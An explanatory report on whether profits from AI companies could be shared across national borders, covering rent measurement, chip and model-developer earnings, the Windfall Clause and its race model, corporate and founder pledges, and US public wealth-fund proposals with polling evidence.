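# The political feasibility of sharing AI-generated rents across national borders

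## What AI rents are and what sharing them across borders would require

Proposals to share AI-generated rents across national borders respond to the prospect that a few companies, most of them American, will earn very large profits from AI systems and from the chips and computing power behind them. These companies' customers, and the workers whose jobs the systems change, live all over the world. Researchers, international bodies and some of the companies themselves have suggested passing part of the gains to other countries through taxes, global funds, voluntary pledges, cheaper access to the technology and other means. Little research has examined whether any of these could win enough political support to come into force and then survive. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of work at the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis count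 feasibility among the basic questions that remain unexplored.

### Rent, profit and market value

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep capital or labour in an activity. Suppose a small software company has revenue of $10 million a year and spends $6 million on staff, computing and electricity, leaving a profit of $4 million. Its investors have put in $15 million and would move it elsewhere if it returned less than 10%, or $1.5 million a year. That $1.5 million is ordinary profit. The remaining $2.5 million is rent, because the company would carry on without it. A government could tax part of the rent and the company would still have reason to stay in business, though not necessarily in the same country.

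Rent usually comes from something that rivals cannot easily copy or buy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives two reasons to expect it in AI. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies dominate the world market, and software can spread almost at once to whatever hardware is available, which favours a single winner. Ownership is concentrated even within the United States. The American Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of listed shares.

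Tax authorities cannot observe the return investors would have accepted, so tax rules instead use residual profit, which is profit above a set normal return, here 10% of revenue. For the small software company, residual profit is $3 million, half a million more than the true rent. The gap can be larger in a business that needs a lot of capital for each dollar of sales, such as a data centre. Risk also distorts the measure. If ten groups of investors each put $10 billion into a separate AI company, and nine lose everything while the tenth gets back $110 billion, the surviving company will report a very large residual profit even though the investors as a whole have earned 10%. If they had expected a tax to take most of the winner's gain, all ten groups might not have invested. Any company facing such a tax can reasonably argue that its profit compensates for this kind of risk, and it will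 be hard to tell from its accounts how far that is true.

Market value is the price that buyers of shares put on all the future profits they expect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The shares opened 34% above their offer price, which briefly took the company past $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The rise added about half a trillion dollars of market value but no new profit that a government could have taxed.

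### Where the profits arise

In the AI supply chain, chip companies design and make processors, cloud companies fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power, model developers use that power to train and run AI models, and application companies build the models into products such as coding or customer service tools. As of autumn 2026, chip companies earn the overwhelming majority of the profits visible in company accounts.

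NVIDIA, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the three months to 25 October, more than double the figure a year earlier. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for NVIDIA and others, kept 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes TSMC's record quarterly net profit to demand for AI.

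The two best-known model developers lost money over roughly the same months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic had almost $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million.

| Company (place in the chain) | Headquarters | Revenue, one quarter | Operating profit | Residual profit | Source |
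|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chip design) | United States | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $65.9 billion | NVIDIA |
| TSMC (chip manufacture) | Taiwan | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | $22.8 billion | 박 |
| Anthropic (models) | United States | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | none | Dina |
| OpenAI (models) | United States | $10 billion | –$10.9 billion (adjusted) | none | Dina |

The residual profits and TSMC's operating profit in dollars are calculated from the reported figures. They overstate what AI alone brings in, because TSMC also makes chips for Apple and about 7% of NVIDIA's sales come from outside data centres. The two developers' figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Anthropic also had a positive margin of 15% on an adjusted basis, which leaves out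 certain costs.

Rent in cloud computing is harder to measure. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American, and their accounts combine AI computing with storage, databases and other services, so outsiders can only estimate the AI profit. Rent in applications is the most doubtful. A company that builds on someone else's model has to pay the developer and compete with others doing the same, and much of the gain may go to its customers.

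Some of the money that developers lose becomes their suppliers' income. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to the cost of renting extra computing power. A scheme that took a share of profits from model developers alone would therefore have raised nothing from either company's reported operating results that quarter, while tens of billions of dollars in residual profit went to companies further up the supply chain.

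Investors expect this to change. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growiec and colleagues suggest that the industry is deliberately keeping prices low for now to grow quickly. But the expected rent depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Rijo reports that Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, was about $68 billion.

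AI developers may never be the main winners. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, output requires both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, thinking becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. The share of income that goes to AI software then tends towards zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, while hardware's share tends towards one. The model leaves out monopoly power, so it cannot show how much of that income would be rent, but it does give a reason not to tie a sharing scheme too tightly to the companies that train AI.

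### Home countries and market countries

A multinational's home country is where it is headquartered, and a market country is one where it has customers or users, whether or not it has offices there. Most of the large AI companies are headquartered in the United States. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese, with smaller developers in France and the United Arab Emirates. They borrow the terms "Compute North" for the few countries with advanced chips on their own soil and "Compute South" for countries that must rent computing power from them.

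Growiec and colleagues write the income that a country's residents keep from owning AI as (1 – *t*)(1 – *f*)*R*, where *R* is everything the country's AI services earn, *f* is the fraction of the AI that foreigners own and *t* is the tax rate. If a country's AI services earn $10 billion a year and foreigners own 90% of the AI, residents keep $1 billion before tax. If foreigners own all of it, residents keep nothing as owners, and AI earnings can reach them only through a tax or a transfer from abroad. Residents may still gain a great deal as users, from cheaper medical advice or faster work, but those gains are not rent and do not require an agreement to share it.

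### What can cross a border

Benefit-sharing means deliberately passing the gains from a technology or resource to countries that do not control it. Clare and colleagues distinguish three things AI benefit-sharing could provide. The first is money, through company pledges, larger aid budgets, or a global fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The second is access to finished AI systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. The third is the means to build AI: computing power, data, training for engineers, and knowledge of how to train models.

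Sharing chips and know-how would do the most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but leading states guard them most closely, for military reasons and for fear of misuse. Access to AI may be easier to share, since companies want new customers anyway and a government may want other countries to use its own country's technology rather than a rival's. But access can leave the recipient dependent on a foreign supplier. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility, though Clare and colleagues expect significant practical difficulties in sharing it and note that companies may resist giving up profits.

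They also raise the possibility that none of this will be necessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and the price of using advanced ones is falling fast. Falling prices spread the benefits of use, and when they come from competition, they also shrink developers' rent. They do much less to reduce chipmakers' rent, and NVIDIA's margins have held up while models have become cheaper.

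Before AI rents can be shared across borders, somebody must have the right to collect them. In the AI company's home country, that takes either a law, which the legislature can refuse to pass, or a voluntary promise, which directors and shareholders can decline to make. One proposed promise is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits. A country where people use the AI has a weaker claim to tax the profit, because long-standing rules tie that right mainly to a company's physical presence. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinationals also shift profits on paper by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose a token tax instead, a surcharge on the units of text by which developers bill for their models. At a rate of 10%, the government of the user's country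 would collect 10 cents on each dollar of use. The home country can still retaliate with tariffs, as the United States threatened to do over earlier European taxes on digital companies.

Next, whoever has collected the money must decide to send it abroad. A finance ministry with a deficit, a parliament or voters can block the transfer in every new budget. Taxing where people use AI has a large political advantage because a poorer country can collect the tax itself and doesn't need the transfer.

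Finally, sharing rents requires a channel to deliver the money, which could be an aid agency, an international fund, or direct payments to individuals. Contributing governments can hold up a fund while they argue over who controls it. The recipient's government can refuse the terms or keep the money. People without a bank account or a mobile phone are hard to pay.

### Political feasibility

A mechanism is politically feasible if the people and institutions whose consent it needs would plausibly give that consent, and keep giving it after elections and changes of government. Political feasibility is separate from desirability, whether the mechanism would make the world better or fairer, and from technical workability, whether officials could run it. Irwin and colleagues consider objections of all three kinds to their own token tax. The tax might be undesirable because it could discourage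 innovation and slow the spread of cheap AI. It is hard to administer because auditors cannot yet verify token counts reliably without inside access to the models. The political objection is that the United States and China, which hold most of the AI supply chain, could use their economic weight to stop smaller countries from adopting the tax, and better auditing would not prevent this.

Their answer to it is a coalition of willing countries, and they cite as precedent the European Union's data protection and AI laws, which passed despite American opposition. This precedent is weaker than it looks because those laws regulated companies without taking a share of their revenue, and because an EU-wide tax normally needs the agreement of every member state, which the two laws did not need. Opinion polls such as the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey are also only partial evidence. They can show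 what voters would accept, but a mechanism often needs the consent of a legislature, a company's board or a foreign government.

A better guide is how far similar mechanisms have actually got. Five stages of traction make the comparison possible:

1. Proposed: someone has published a design, but nobody with the power to adopt it has done so.
2. Formally agreed: governments have signed an agreement or passed a law that has yet to take effect, or a company has made a binding promise.
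3. In force: the obligation applies.
4. Collecting money: companies or governments have paid.
5. Money reaching people in poorer countries.

A mechanism can complete one stage without reaching the next. Governments can sign an agreement that their parliaments never ratify. A pledge can bind a company but raise nothing for years if the company's profits stay below the level that triggers payment. A tax can raise billions that all stay in a rich country's treasury. A mechanism can also return to an earlier stage if a new government repeals it.

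### An example company

A hypothetical American AI company with annual revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion provides a basis for comparing how much different mechanisms would raise. Its 40% margin is well below those of NVIDIA and TSMC and far above any that OpenAI has reported. With a normal return set at 10% of revenue, or $10 billion, its residual profit is $30 billion.

| Where the customers are | Share of sales | Revenue | Residual profit, if divided by sales |
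|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| European Union | 25% | $25 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Other richer countries | 15% | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Lower-income countries | 10% | $10 billion | $3 billion |

Dividing the profit by sales is only one possible rule, and it favours countries that already buy a lot of AI. If lower-income countries could tax their $3 billion at 20%, they would receive $600 million a year. The United States could provide the same sum by taxing the whole $30 billion at 20% and sending them a tenth of the proceeds. Letting those countries tax the profit themselves would require the United States and the company to accept their right to do so. Sending them American tax revenue would leave American taxing rights unchanged, but Congress would have to keep approving the payment.

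Now suppose the company has the same revenue and customers but makes a loss, as OpenAI does. It would have no residual profit, and any tax or pledge that depends on profit would raise nothing. A charge on revenue would still raise money, but it would increase either the company's loss or the prices its customers pay.

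## The Windfall Clause and other pledges by AI companies

A company can promise to give money away without waiting for any government to act. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed proposal of this kind. An AI company that signs the clause contractually commits to donating part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It signs before anyone knows which company will earn such profits.

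### How the clause works

The other party to the contract is a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. Each year the company compares its profit before income tax, including the profits of its subsidiaries, with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. The thresholds therefore rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues give illustrative rates that, like income tax rates, each apply only to the profit within a bracket. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round figure at market exchange rates.

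| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total, about $251 billion, is a little over 10% of its profit.

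The 1% rate is deliberately low and roughly matches what a typical large American company gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues reserve the word "windfall" for profits above 1% of gross world product, which no company in history appears to have earned. The small payments below that level would give the distributor time to work out its procedures. They would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended to make a binding promise.

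The example company's $40 billion profit is a third of the first threshold, so it would owe nothing. Its profit would have to reach $180 billion before it owed $600 million, the sum that lower-income countries would collect by taxing their share of its residual profit at 20%. Even then, the money might not go to those countries. O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default, but leave open whether to divide the money equally among states, divide it in proportion to population, or put poorer countries first.

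### Companies already past the first threshold

In 2020 the only company in the second bracket was Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Since then several companies with large AI businesses have passed the 0.1% threshold, including NVIDIA and Google's parent, Alphabet. NVIDIA (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of $141.5 billion for the financial year that ended in January, on which it would have owed about $215 million. Its after-tax profit over the four quarters to October was about $226 billion, which would put the payment above $1 billion. Alphabet made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to Verdict, so its pre-tax profit was also above the threshold.

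These results depend on how the contract measures world output. Economists often adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises gross world product to around $200 trillion and the first threshold to $200 billion. NVIDIA's profit in its last full financial year would fall short of that threshold, but its profit over the four most recent quarters would reach it.

The definition of profit also matters. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, yet its net income fell 24% (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Net income fell mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. Pre-tax profit includes such gains and losses, so donations under the clause would partly follow the stock market.

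### Whether directors may sign

Directors have to act in their company's interest, which seems hard to reconcile with a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business judgement but expect donations to be reasonable in size. As a guide, judges look to the federal tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this question, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's annual net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

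O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise as of the day the directors made it, when the cost was distant and unlikely, even though a payment of $251 billion might look unreasonable in the year it fell due. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion, but in 2005 they were probably an ordinary form of pay. The comparison is persuasive for a start-up but would be less so for a company that already expected windfall profits when it signed.

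### The political case

The Windfall Clause needs the consent of a few boards of directors, but no treaty or legislative vote, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments would agree to tax AI profits and share the proceeds worldwide. The main argument for expecting boards to consent is that the promise costs little while large profits look improbable.

Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and otherwise would never earn enough to owe anything under the Windfall Clause. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues discount this at 10% a year, allow for the 99% chance of owing nothing, and put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. The drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars. A company that signed the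 clause might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. These benefits would begin when it signed, decades before any large payment.

The cost of signing rises with the company's chance of success. If that chance were 10%, the same calculation would give $6.5 billion. The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the most reason to refuse, while a company with little chance can sign for the publicity. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that companies should sign early. Investors already value both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, so the time when signing would have cost least has probably passed, even though neither company has come near the first threshold.

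### A model of when companies would join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a different reason to sign. It starts from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the company with the highest *c* – *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and every other company's is 1 – *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much a company minds losing.

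If *e* is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its closest rival's, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If it were any more careful, the rival would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. The result is a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose both companies promise to donate a share of their profits if they win, and they value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep. The loser also values the winner's donations, so losing is less bad and the rival has less reason to cut corners on safety. A promise to donate about 71% of the profits is just enough for the leader to choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of its profits, because it no longer faces a 60% chance of ending up with nothing.

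Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies that do not yet know who is ahead, both would gain by pledging all their windfall profits if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With more competitors, or more closely matched ones, companies would gain even if they valued a donated dollar less than that. Once companies learn who is ahead, the leader would like to weaken a strong clause but would usually still prefer it to having no clause.

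These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one winner, and nobody can earn windfall profits without risking a disaster that hurts all competitors equally. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company can block it. A leader with a large enough advantage to win while being fully safe has nothing to gain by joining, and a chip company such as NVIDIA is not in this kind of race. Shareholders would also have to value donations highly. Bova and colleagues do not estimate how highly real shareholders value them, and shareholders may well value them less when the recipients live abroad.

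### Breaking or renegotiating the promise

In the model, the winner always pays, and the companies are reluctant to leave the clause only while the race is still on. Once a company has won and avoided disaster, keeping all the profits is worth 1 to it and paying is worth 0.71, so only the law or public pressure can make it pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely on contract law to make the Windfall Clause enforceable. American courts often enforce promises to charities, and Delaware judges are reluctant to take away the contractual rights of an innocent party, such as the distributor of the funds, even if a shareholder objects. The contract can cover subsidiaries, so a company can't avoid paying by moving profits between them. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed would not help much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

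O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure what would happen if the company became one of the most powerful organisations in the world, because it might overwhelm the distributor in court or bribe officials. They suggest giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees.

A company can also get out of a promise by agreement, since a distributor that depends on it for money or board members may accept weaker terms without objecting. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its non-profit parent, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite this cap as a precedent for the clause. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider its effect on society, and has replaced the capped stakes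 with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, according to Leodex's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250M to AI economic transition and worker support*. The stake is valuable, but the cap was removed before OpenAI had made any profit.

Breaking up the company would also reduce the payment, because the brackets apply to each company separately. If regulators split the company with a $2.4 trillion profit in half, the total owed would fall from $251 billion to about $22 billion. The contract would have to treat successor companies as one to prevent this.

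### Home governments

A home government can tax the profits before the distributor receives anything, and a private contract cannot override tax law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a suitable tax should replace the donation, so that the company doesn't pay twice. They would accept a legitimate global tax but not a poorly designed national one, and an independent body would decide which taxes qualify. If that body were too lenient, the United States could collect the money, spend it at home and release the company from its promise to everyone else.

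A government could also forbid the transfer or take over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nationalising a company that had promised to share its profits worldwide would anger other countries. The prospect of that anger might deter smaller states from seizing the company's foreign subsidiaries, but it is a weak deterrent against the United States, where voters could gain from keeping the money. Even if a government might later reduce the payments, the promise may be worth more than a global tax that no country adopts.

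### Acting before wealth concentrates

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object to the clause's timing. It requires large payments only after one company has gained extraordinary economic power, which tends to bring political power. By then the company may be able to overturn or ignore its promise. Governments may also intervene long before a company reaches that point. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of gross world product in the 1970s, and the authorities broke it up. A company with *profits* of 1% of gross world product would be far larger.

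Huang and Manning also argue that the payments would be too small, but they mistakenly calculate that a company with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would donate about 1.81% of those profits. Under the brackets, it would donate 1.81% of gross world product, which is about 18% of its profits. On the assumptions used here, that is $2.2 trillion a year. Their point about timing still holds.

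Huang and Manning favour predistribution, which means spreading the ability to earn from AI before the gains concentrate. Their examples include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, support for more languages, internet infrastructure, and incentives to build AI for health and farming. Many of these could help poorer countries now, but they would also cost money now, and governments and companies with other uses for that money would have to agree. The Windfall Clause avoids that difficulty by requiring almost nothing today. Lowering its thresholds would bring payments forward but make companies less willing to sign. Huang and Manning accept that the two approaches are compatible, and O'Keefe and colleagues say other policies should accompany the clause, which they present as a remedy for one unlikely scenario.

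### What companies and founders have pledged

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause since 2020, and the clause is still only a published proposal. Companies, foundations and founders have instead mostly pledged fixed sums or shares of personal wealth.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $250 million to helping workers and economies adjust to AI. That is less than a thousandth of the value of its 26% stake in OpenAI, which would be worth about $325 billion at the company's November valuation. The plans include job-search support, insurance against lost wages, and research on windfall taxes and public wealth funds, according to Jobbi. Most of these are measures that governments adopt for their own residents. The foundation had earlier announced $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. Such research can benefit people anywhere,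 but it does not give poorer countries a claim on the money.

One pledge names beneficiaries abroad. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to clinics in African countries, starting with Rwanda. Part of the support is technology and technical help, and the amount does not grow with OpenAI's profits.

Founders have promised larger fractions of their own wealth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by very wealthy people to give away more than half of their wealth. Neither pledge reserves money for particular countries, so the founders could spend all of it at home. But pledges of stock can raise money even while a company is losing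 money. A founder who owned 2% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion and gave away 80% of that stake would donate $24 billion, if the shares held their price.

An older model is Google's announcement, before it went public in 2004, that it would give its foundation roughly 1% of its equity and profits. O'Keefe and colleagues report that Google followed through the next year. A flat 1% of the example company's profits would be $400 million a year.

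### The Windfall Trust

If companies did sign, somebody would have to hold and distribute the money. In the Foresight Institute talk *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova described a trust that would own the assets on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first, steadily raising the lowest incomes in the world. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* similarly presents the project as a social safety net available to people in every country.

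The Windfall Trust, the organisation that now uses the name, works mainly on policy. Its founder and chief executive is Adrian Brown, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents its published atlas of policy options as a starting point for policymakers. In July 2026 it brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington for a workshop on economic scenarios, according to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. It has also helped run an opinion survey on sharing AI's gains, and OpenAI includes the Trust's project on national working groups in a list of policy research.

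The global payments are still only a proposal. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that planning for a worldwide dividend should start now, but the trust cannot pay one until a company or government supplies the money.

### Paying for useful work

Francesco Fuso Nerini, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, proposed another way to distribute AI wealth in a 2026 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the Environmental Change Institute's summary, people and organisations would be paid for work that benefits society or the environment, such as restoring ecosystems, distributing food or improving health in their communities. AI systems and other participants would check the work, and the results would be public. Fuso Nerini calls this approach "bottom-up", in contrast to top-down windfall taxes and wealth funds.

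A health worker in Malawi, for example, might record her visits to patients, have other health workers confirm them, and receive money from an international fund. Because the scheme pays for useful work, it could be easier to defend to donors than an unconditional transfer. It would do less for people who are too ill to work or cannot easily document what they do. Fuso Nerini suggests funding it from AI-generated wealth, philanthropic funds or matching contributions. He also suggests voluntary contributions from leading AI companies, similar to those the Cali Fund seeks from companies that use genetic data from nature. The health worker's payments would therefore depend on a company, a donor or a government agreeing to fund them.

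## Public wealth funds that would own AI shares

A windfall pledge leaves a company's ownership unchanged and relies on the company to pay. A public wealth fund could instead own some of the company's shares and collect profits as other shareholders do. The state owns the fund and uses its returns for public spending or payments to citizens. In 2025 and 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several such funds and a related "AI dividend". None of these proposals includes payments to other countries.

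### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most detailed proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the total. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

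The tax would cover AI chips, data centres, AI models and advanced robots, so it would reach the companies that earn most of the profit today. A company with other lines of business, such as Amazon, would have to split off its AI operations within 90 days, and the government would take half of only those operations. The bill also has rules to stop companies moving offshore to avoid the tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

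Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a company that slows down may pay smaller dividends.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on "direct payments to the American people" and on health care, education and housing in the United States. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million residents. The bill doesn't define "the American people", so Congress would have to decide whether to include noncitizen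 immigrants or citizens who live abroad. People in other countries would receive nothing, even though the bill's findings describe AI as a product of humanity's collective knowledge whose wealth "must benefit humanity".

The source of the cash is less clear. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends. Because it would own half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. If NVIDIA had paid out all of its after-tax profit from the past four quarters, about $226 billion, the fund would have received about $113 billion. When a reporter asked what would happen if companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic stayed unprofitable, Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on the shares: "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Fortune 2026).

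The example company has the same problem. Half of its $40 billion profit is $20 billion, or a little under $60 per American. If investors valued the company at 25 times its profit, or $1 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $500 billion and the 5% payout would be $25 billion. Even if the company distributed all its profit, the fund would receive $5 billion less than it needed for the payout.

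As of August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the same day. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A later version might be easier to pass than most AI legislation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. But that procedure excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget, so the commission's powers over companies might have to be dropped.

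Public ownership also has some support on the right. In June President Trump said he would talk to AI companies about government stakes, and spoke of giving "pieces" to the American public. Sanders's plan would benefit the same group, but the two ideas differ in almost every other way.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Alex Bores

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and give every citizen a stake, according to The Decoder. Spreading the investments would protect the fund if AI companies did badly, but less of its income would come from AI rents. OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but the proposed fund would be national, with no foreign recipients.

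Sam Altman had published a more specific version in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) says that companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an American Equity Fund. Every adult American would receive cash and shares. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the example company would contribute $25 billion in shares in the first year, even if it made no profit. None of that would go abroad.

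Sanders's bill also cites Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) lists nine groups of policy ideas from outside experts and others, and says they are not necessarily the company's views. National funds with stakes in AI are among the ideas for a future with dramatic job losses.

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a smaller measure for now, investment accounts for "every American" that the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. It lists AI wealth funds among possible responses to record unemployment but says it is not yet ready to advocate any of those responses. Anthropic describes the framework's principles as global and notes that social protection schemes cover only 52% of the world's population, but the accounts would be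 for Americans only.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI dividend that would begin only if AI did serious damage to employment. His *AI Is Moving Fast* lists possible triggers, such as a sustained fall in the share of people who have or want work. The money would come from a tax on AI use, changes to how the tax system treats labour and capital, and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. For example, a warrant to buy a $100 share at $300 would pay nothing unless the price passed $300, and would be worth $200 if the price reached $500. The government would therefore collect on the warrants only if the companies became extraordinarily successful.

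This makes warrants easier for a company to accept than losing half its shares today. Even so, political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily against Bores, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June, with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39% at the time of Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The defeat is weak evidence about support for the dividend, since he was also known for writing New York's AI safety law. The plan would have made direct payments only to Americans.

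### What the polls asked

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June 2026, just as Sanders introduced his bill. It asked whether they supported a proposed law requiring AI companies to hand over half of their shares to a fund "owned by the American public". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% were in favour, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. A randomly chosen group saw a version that named Sanders, and support in that group was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

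Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for the full sample. If the two groups were the same size, each had a margin of about 4 points, so chance alone could explain most or all of the five-point difference between 69% and 64%. The drop among Republicans is larger and fits the usual pattern of voters liking a policy less once they learn that an opponent proposed it. In a real campaign, voters would regularly hear the plan linked to Sanders or another politician.

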